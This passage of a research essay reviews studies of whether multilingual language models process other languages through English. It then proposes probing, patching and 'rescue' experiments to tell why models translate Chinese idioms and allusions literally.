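In the middle layers of both models, English was the most common language for correct answers, but it accounted for only 31% of them in Aya-23 and 49% in Llama-3.1. Most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked at whole sentences and found a larger role for English. They had four models write in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the model wrote it. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but the grammatical word *du* did not. For Mandarin, which has no words spelled the same as in English to inflate the count, these were the shares of words that appeared in English first:

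| Model | Words that appeared in English first |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the widest range of languages, relied on English least. Schut and colleagues also tried to push the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector to their activations. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the language the model was writing. This is evidence that the models rely on English, and it doesn't depend on the lens.

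The logit lens may exaggerate how much English there is in a model's activations. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods, including the logit lens, to the same activations. Another method, which didn't involve words, recorded where activations from each language tend to cluster, then measured which cluster a new activation was closest to. The logit lens gave much more weight to English. Between half and three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1's layers, activations still looked strongly English on the logit lens but were already closer to the clusters for the task's languages.

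An activation can therefore resemble other Chinese activations and still produce an English word when a researcher applies the model's scoring step to it. This weakens the case for a translation barrier less than it weakens the claim that models work in English. Bafna and colleagues accepted a correct concept in any language except the source language, so their main result doesn't depend on whether the lens favours English.

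A shared middle stage can also form in a model trained without any English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its middle layers had many features that responded to all four languages, much like the middle layers of models trained mostly on English. Harrasse and colleagues attribute models' worse performance in languages other than English partly to weak features in the last layers, which supports the translation barrier by a different method. They also found weaker groups of features in the middle layers, and early layers whose capacity went to reassembling Arabic words from fragments, which suggests that the loss isn't confined to the output.

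### Separate heads for language and for equivalence

A model may use different parts to choose the target language and to preserve the meaning. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this in several model families, using ordinary sentences translated between English and ten other languages, in both directions.

Each prompt contained five example translations followed by a new sentence. The researchers replaced the example translations with correct translations into various other languages to find the attention heads that carry information about the target language. They replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language to find the heads that carry the information that the task is translation. In both cases, they set one head at a time to its average activation on prompts with the original examples and measured how much more likely the correct next token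 became.

Fewer than 1% of attention heads made a marked difference. The heads that mattered for language were largely separate from those that mattered for translation, and less than a quarter of the top 5% for language were also in the top 5% for translation. When the researchers gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no instruction and added the average outputs of 1% of the heads of each kind, it translated the sentence about as well as when they asked it to. Adding the outputs of only one kind worked badly.

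When Gemma translated out of English, removing 1% of the language heads made it mix several languages in one sentence. When it translated into English, it still wrote in English, but removing the translation heads made the translations much worse. English seems to be the model's default output language, which is consistent with the special status of English in Bafna and colleagues' results.

The translation-head vectors that Lasnier and colleagues added plausibly lead the model to write *something equivalent* to the source, while other components supply the content. The vectors can't carry the meaning of a particular sentence, because they are averages over many unrelated sentences. A vector from one pair of languages also usually works for another, and when the vectors are read out as words, they give an odd assortment in many scripts, including "Pérez" and "Pokémon".

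That leaves open what counts as equivalent. Both sets of heads could work perfectly while the model translated the Cao Cao saying word for word, because a literal translation is also faithful to the words. An experiment could compute one vector from examples that translate idioms by their meaning and another from examples that translate them literally. If the first vector made the model translate idioms outside those examples by their meaning, those meanings must already have been present in the model.

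### An allusion on a detour through English

Suppose a model translates the line about 鸿雁 from Chinese into Japanese by way of the English word "goose". Japanese has separate words for a wild goose (*kari* or *gan*) and a farmyard goose (*gachō*), and "goose" covers both. Japanese also has *gansho*, literally "goose writing", an old word for a letter that comes from the same story of Su Wu. A direct translation could easily keep the allusion. A translation that relied only on the English word would lose the bird's role as a messenger, and might even use the word for a farmyard goose.

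Models probably don't translate so strictly through English. An activation that a lens decodes as "goose" isn't limited to the English word's meaning and may also contain something about letters or exile. The model can also attend directly to the Chinese characters while it writes the Japanese. And multilingual models can form associations that English lacks. Harrasse and colleagues found features in one of their multilingual models that link the Arabic *qalb*, "heart", to an older sense of change or transformation.

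A weaker version of the problem is more plausible. If the middle layers mostly represent what languages have in common, they will represent a bird in autumn well, because every language can describe one. Only a few literary traditions treat the bird as a messenger, so the model would have to represent that meaning separately and might lose it first. None of these experiments tested this, because they used single words, open-ended writing or ordinary sentences.

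One simple check, which needs no access to the model's activations, is to have the model translate the Cao Cao saying from Chinese into Japanese. The Japanese counterpart is *uwasa o sureba kage ga sasu*, roughly "talk about someone and their shadow appears". Neither the Chinese nor the Japanese saying mentions a devil. If the model wrote about a devil turning up, the English idiom would be the most likely source.

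## A test that could tell the cases apart

When a probe succeeds on an idiom that the model mistranslated, it is tempting to conclude that the model recognised the idiom and lost it later. For "kick the bucket", the argument goes like this:

1. A probe can tell figurative uses of the phrase from literal ones.
2. So the model represents the phrase as figurative.
3. So the model could have used that information when it translated.
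4. So the mistake arose later, between the representation and the output.

Chelombitko and colleagues make roughly this argument about mythology when they write that "the failure is at readout, not at representation", although they support the last step with further experiments. Each step can fail even when the previous step holds.

### From a successful probe to a late mistake

The activation that a probe receives still contains much of the sentence's wording. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in its input. The probe may therefore have learned to identify the phrase as figurative itself, rather than detecting that the model had done so. It may also have learned something easier, such as that figurative uses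 of "kick the bucket" tend to occur near words like "hospital".

Even if the model represents the phrase as figurative, it may do so too late for the translation to use. Suppose the meaning of the Cao Cao saying first appears at 到 in layer 20 of a 28-layer model. Attention in each layer reads what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so the meaning can't reach the English words before layer 21. If the heads that carry content into the translation are in layers 12 to 18, they can't carry this meaning, even though a probe at layer 20 would detect it.

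It also matters which position an activation is copied from. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two models solve reasoning questions step by step. They copied activations from the written steps, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, only 17% of the activations from Llama-3.1-8B and 28% of those from Qwen2.5-7B led to the right answer. Without any patch, the models answered 46% and 52% of the questions correctly, so patching lowered accuracy on average. A run can contain useful information even if some of its activations don't help when copied into another run.

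The last step assumes that the model had the meaning and then lost it. But a model can mark a phrase as figurative without ever having learned what it means. Alternatively, the literal reading may have been stronger from the early layers onwards.

### From a failed probe to missing knowledge

The opposite argument is that if the probe finds nothing, the information isn't there, so the model never recognised the phrase and needs to learn more idioms.

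A probe can miss information because it looks at the wrong layer or position, has too few examples, or is too simple. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a more puzzling case. Function vectors make a model perform a task when added to its activations. On a task about the colours of objects, they worked in most of the models tested, with success rates between 48% and 90%, but none of the decoders tested could recover the task's structure from the activations.

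*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) proposes a detectability threshold for deciding when a probe's failure is meaningful. For idioms, a researcher could add an artificial signal to the activations and gradually strengthen it until the probe detects it. If the probe missed signals strong enough to change the translation, its failure on real idioms would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't recognised them.

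A model might also recognise a phrase without the general mark that the probe is meant to detect. For example, it could translate the Cao Cao saying directly as "speak of the devil" because it has memorised that pair.

Finally, information that is missing from one run may still be stored in the model's weights. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compared probing with prompting on analogies in literary texts and found that each method could reveal information the other missed. So a model might explain an idiom correctly even if a probe found no trace of its meaning while the model was translating. In that case, getting the model to retrieve the stored meaning might help more than further training on idioms.

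### Control tasks and baselines

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising words. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. They then calculated:

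selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

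Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The same could happen with idioms, since a probe might do well in early layers mainly by identifying the idiom.

For an idiom probe, the control would give each idiom a random label and use it for every sentence containing that idiom. If the probe scored 88% on the real labels and 80% on the random ones, memorising the idioms could account for most of its success. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, this check ruled out six false positives, including a decoder for one Llama model that scored 82% on the colour task but 88% on its control.

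Researchers disagree about what a control score means. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74% on random labels, even though other evidence suggested that the method itself learned little. The random labels still depend on the words, and the model's activations contain information about the words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that control tasks don't suit its probes because memorising words wouldn't help them.

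Testing on unseen phrases prevents this kind of memorising, but it also makes the control uninformative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained some probes to predict properties of short word sequences and tested them only on sequences absent from the training data. The control probes did worse than guessing the average, so subtracting their negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probes' scores. Similarly, the control for an idiom probe with two labels should score about 50% on new idioms, so subtracting its score only corrects for guessing.

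A probe for figurative idioms could achieve high selectivity by detecting the topic of the sentence. If figurative idioms tend to appear in sentences about people's feelings, the probe could learn to detect feelings. It would then work on new idioms and beat a control trained on random labels, because those labels have nothing to do with the topic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong for idioms.

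A surface baseline catches this better. The researcher trains the same classifier on the words around the phrase, on the phrase's frequency and surprisal, and on the model's starting vectors. Only accuracy above all of these is evidence that the model has added something. Frequency needs particular care because erasing frequency information from older translation models turned nearly as many paraphrases into literal translations as erasing idiom information did. Sentences built from the same template should also be either all in the training data or all in the test data.

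### Patches that carry the answer

A patch may bring in information that the run being tested never had.

Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, averaged the activations that had led to the right answer for each question and subtracted half the average of those that hadn't. Then, in the run where the model answered immediately, they turned the last activation to point in the resulting direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. Directions averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement.

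The researchers needed the right answers to find these directions. On a true-or-false question, an activation that just made the model write "True" would count as a success whenever the statement was true. Pointing the run towards the average *unsuccessful* activation reduced Llama's accuracy to 9%, well below chance on many of the tasks. This suggests that some directions carried particular answers, although they may also have disrupted the output. On arithmetic, where the model wrote short working steps before answering, the directions seem to have done more than carry an answer.

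In a translation experiment, someone who tried hundreds of patches and kept the one that produced "speak of the devil" would have much the same problem. It would be safer to choose the layer and position using one set of phrases and report the results on another.

Removing information has a different weakness. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information. The information may survive in other directions, so an unchanged translation doesn't show that the model wasn't using it. Training a new probe after the erasure shows whether any readable information is left.

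### The closest existing work

Nobody appears to have run a probing or patching test on allusions while a model translates them. The closest study is R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues' *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), which covers idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic. They collected 1,801 expressions and sentences, each with a literal and a figurative English translation. In a sample of 100 translations by GPT-4.1, they judged 57 correct and found literal renderings in 43.

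They also examined 13 open models layer by layer. For each text, they averaged the activations over all its tokens and checked whether the Arabic was closer to the figurative English translation or the literal one. At the last layer, the figurative translation was closer about 26% of the time for ALLaM and 70% to 75% of the time for the JAIS models. But when offered both translations, one of those JAIS models picked the figurative one only 15% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

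The comparison is biased because a literal translation shares more words with the source. R'baiti and colleagues acknowledge that wording, sentence structure and differences between the two languages could affect the scores. The test compares finished texts, so it can't show what a model represents as it chooses each English word.

### An experiment on one open model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a practical choice. It is small and no longer new, but it should make plenty of mistakes to study. Several of the experiments described earlier also used models from the same family. There is a verbaliser for it too. According to Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the verbaliser reads the output of block 20, and its descriptions preserve about 75% of the variance in activations from texts like those used in training.

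The model would translate from Chinese into English, using these materials:

| Material | Example | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Idioms used both ways | 吃醋, "eat vinegar", for a jealous person and for someone eating vinegar | Marking this use as figurative, and knowing that the phrase is an idiom |
| Invented sayings | A Chinese version of "a wet goat buys no lantern" | Retrieving a meaning, and making one up |
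| Allusions with one word changed | 鸿雁, "swan goose", replaced by 麻雀, "sparrow" | Reacting to the allusion, and reacting to a bird in an autumn poem |
| Famous and obscure sources | Su Wu's goose, and a story few readers know | Failing to retrieve a source, and never having learned it |

The idioms could come from Almheiri and colleagues' collection, which has 300 in Chinese, all with both figurative and literal uses. Native speakers wrote the example sentences for it, so the model is unlikely to have memorised published translations of them.

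A word substituted into an allusion should not evoke another one. "Sparrow" is a safer replacement for "swan goose" than "wild duck", because one of the best-known lines by the Tang writer Wang Bo has a lone duck flying over autumn water.

A model's own judgement is a poor guide to which sayings it recognises. For *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) wrote 200 fake Persian sayings, including "The sun won't stay behind the clouds", which replaces "moon" in a real saying with "sun". DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the fakes as real when asked whether they were fake, but only 3.5% when asked whether they were real.

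The model would do three separate tasks with each sentence: translate it, explain the phrase in it, and copy it out. If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a sentence placed before the instruction has the same activations in all three tasks, provided that everything before it is also the same. If the model explains the phrase correctly but translates it literally, the difference must therefore arise after the sentence. The model might retrieve the meaning only when it processes the word "explain". Putting the instruction first would show whether the task also changes how the model processes the phrase.

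The most useful test compares good and bad translations of the same phrase by the same model. Generating several translations of one sentence gives examples of both, but the activations at the Chinese phrase are identical each time, so this can reveal only differences in how the model writes the translation. Studying how the model reads the idiom requires putting the same idiom in several sentences, only some of which the model translates well. Bilingual judges should score the translations without seeing the measurements, and shouldn't count a literal translation that works in English as a mistake.

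Each kind of recognition needs its own measurement:

- For binding, block attention between the words of the phrase and see how much the activations change, compared with literal phrases that are equally predictable.
- For marking, train a probe on some idioms and test it on others, with a separate test on figurative and literal uses of the same idiom.
- For meaning, compare the activation with plain paraphrases of the right idiom and of other idioms. For 吃醋, it should be closer to "jealous" than to "angry" or "lucky".
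- For an allusion's source, compare it with several stories on the same theme. For the goose, the alternatives to Su Wu should also be stories about exile or separation.

The last comparison is the hardest. *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch* (2025) tested models on classical Chinese, with separate scores for detecting an allusion and naming it. Even annotators with a background in Chinese weren't very accurate. GPT-4, now an old model, scored below 0.1 out of 1 on naming. The test should therefore take its allusions from annotated editions and show the notes to the people scoring the translations.

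The verbaliser can suggest meanings or sources to test, but its descriptions shouldn't count as evidence by themselves, since it can invent details or recognise an allusion that the model missed. The translation prompt shouldn't mention idioms or allusions, because naming a concept can make it appear in a lens readout.

### The rescue test

A rescue test asks whether adding the meaning to a failed run would fix the translation. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a similar method for single words, in which researchers copy activations for a concept from one translation prompt into another and see which word the model writes. For a mistranslated saying, the steps would be:

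1. Run the translation and record how strongly the model prefers the literal wording at the point where good and bad translations diverge. For the Cao Cao saying, that is the choice between "of" and "Cao" after "Speak".
2. Run the model on a second text that contains the meaning, such as an explanation of the saying or a plain Chinese sentence about someone arriving just as people mention him.
3. Copy an activation from the end of that text to 到 in the translating run, at a middle layer, and let the translation continue.
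4. Repeat with an activation from an unrelated explanation.

The activation copied from the explanation has to come from a point after the model has stated the meaning. If the Chinese sentence came first in both prompts, its activations would be identical, so copying one would change nothing. Patching a late layer at the end of the prompt is also a bad idea, because the patch could directly determine the next word.

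The unrelated patch is essential, because any disturbance might make the literal wording less likely. If *g* is the score for "of" minus the score for "Cao", the measure is:

rescue = (change in *g* with the right meaning) − (change in *g* with an unrelated meaning)

Suppose *g* starts at −0.5, so the model writes "Cao". The right patch raises it to 1.0, and a patch from an explanation of a different idiom raises it to 0.6. Both patches make the model write "of", so counting changed translations would show no difference. The changes in *g* are 1.5 and 1.1, and the rescue is the difference between them, 0.4. Nearly three-quarters of the right patch's effect therefore does not depend on the saying's meaning.

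The general figurative direction from Liu and colleagues would be another useful comparison, since it shouldn't contain the meaning of any particular idiom. If adding it worked as well as adding the right meaning, the model probably had the meaning stored and only needed to be steered towards a figurative reading. For an allusion, the unrelated patch should come from a different story on the same theme. Otherwise, the Su Wu patch might improve the line about the goose just by conveying a general mood of exile.

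A successful rescue shows that the model can use the meaning if it has it, but not that the meaning was there before. A removal test checks this by erasing the meaning from the original, failed run. Erasing it should make "speak of the devil" even less likely if the meaning was present but outweighed, and should change little if the model had never retrieved it.

A failed rescue is harder to interpret, because the patch may have gone to the wrong layer, or the unpatched characters may still push the model towards the literal reading. Patching every token of the phrase might avoid the second problem, but it comes close to giving the model a plain paraphrase as input, which even a model that translates everything word for word would translate well.

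### What each cause predicts

Each of the five causes of a literal translation should tend to give a different combination of results. These are only tendencies because a single mistranslation can have more than one cause.

| Cause | During translation | When asked to explain | After adding the meaning | Another useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unit formed | No binding, marking or meaning | Often right, because the question points out the phrase | Improves | A general figurative push may help too |
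| Meaning unknown | Binding and marking, but no meaning | Wrong | Improves with a paraphrase, but not with the model's own explanation | A general figurative push doesn't help |
| Meaning outweighed | Everything present, with a stronger literal reading | Right | Improves, perhaps even with a weak patch | Removing the meaning makes a good translation less likely |
| No way to express it | Everything present | Right in Chinese, but poor in English | Changes little | Supplying suitable English words helps |
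| Translation policy | Everything present | Right | Changes little | A new instruction changes idioms in general |

A policy and an outweighed meaning are still the hardest cases to tell apart, because a strong patch might also override a mild policy. Varying the strength of the patch across many idioms would help. The strength needed to change the translation should vary widely between idioms if the readings compete phrase by phrase, but should be similar for all of them if the model is following a policy.

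### Correcting the probe's count

Suppose the experiment finds that a probe for meaning reports "recognised" for 70% of the mistranslated phrases. This isn't yet an estimate of how many the model recognised, because the probe makes mistakes. If *t* is the true share, *h* the probability that the probe detects a recognised phrase (its hit rate) and *f* the probability that it fires on an unrecognised one (its false-alarm rate), then:

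0.70 = *t* × *h* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Rearranging gives:

*t* = (0.70 − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

If the probe flags 70% of the mistranslated phrases, and has 85% hits and 40% false alarms, the estimated share that the model recognised is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.85 − 0.40) = 67%. If the false-alarm rate is 60%, the estimate falls to (0.70 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 40%, with the same 70% flagged. At 70% false alarms, it falls to zero.

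The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 mistranslated phrases, the 70% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The correction raises this to about 10 points if the false-alarm rate is 40%, and about 18 points if it is 60%, even if the error rates are known exactly.

Those rates are hard to estimate. To measure the hit rate, we need phrases that the model definitely recognised, such as those it translated correctly. But it probably represents these most clearly, so the probe may miss more of the recognised phrases among the mistranslations. If the hit rate for those were 75% instead of 85%, with a false-alarm rate of 40%, the estimate would rise from 67% to 86%.

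To measure a probe's false alarms, we need phrases that the model definitely didn't recognise. Invented sayings work for a meaning probe but not for a marking probe, because the model can reasonably treat an invented saying as figurative. Literal uses of real idioms don't work for a meaning probe, because the model may briefly retrieve the figurative meaning anyway. If the model fails to explain an obscure idiom, it may still have some idea what the idiom means.

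Allusions cause more trouble because nobody has a complete list of them. The system in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* found 296 allusions to the Bible in Cormac McCarthy's novels, and 234 of them were missing from the scholarship it was checked against. Some of those 234 may be mistakes, and others may be real allusions that no critic had recorded. The system's hit rate also depended heavily on the type of allusion, so a single correction for all of them would be misleading. The paper proposes estimating error rates separately for each type.

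It also used passages in McCarthy's style with planted biblical echoes. Researchers could take a similar approach here by inventing 200 Chinese sayings, giving each a meaning and training the model on a random half. Any "recognised" result for the other half would be a false alarm, while one for a taught saying that the model explained and translated well would probably be correct. The random split would keep the two groups similar in wording. The main uncertainty is whether a model stores a newly taught saying in the same way as one that appeared thousands of times in its training data.
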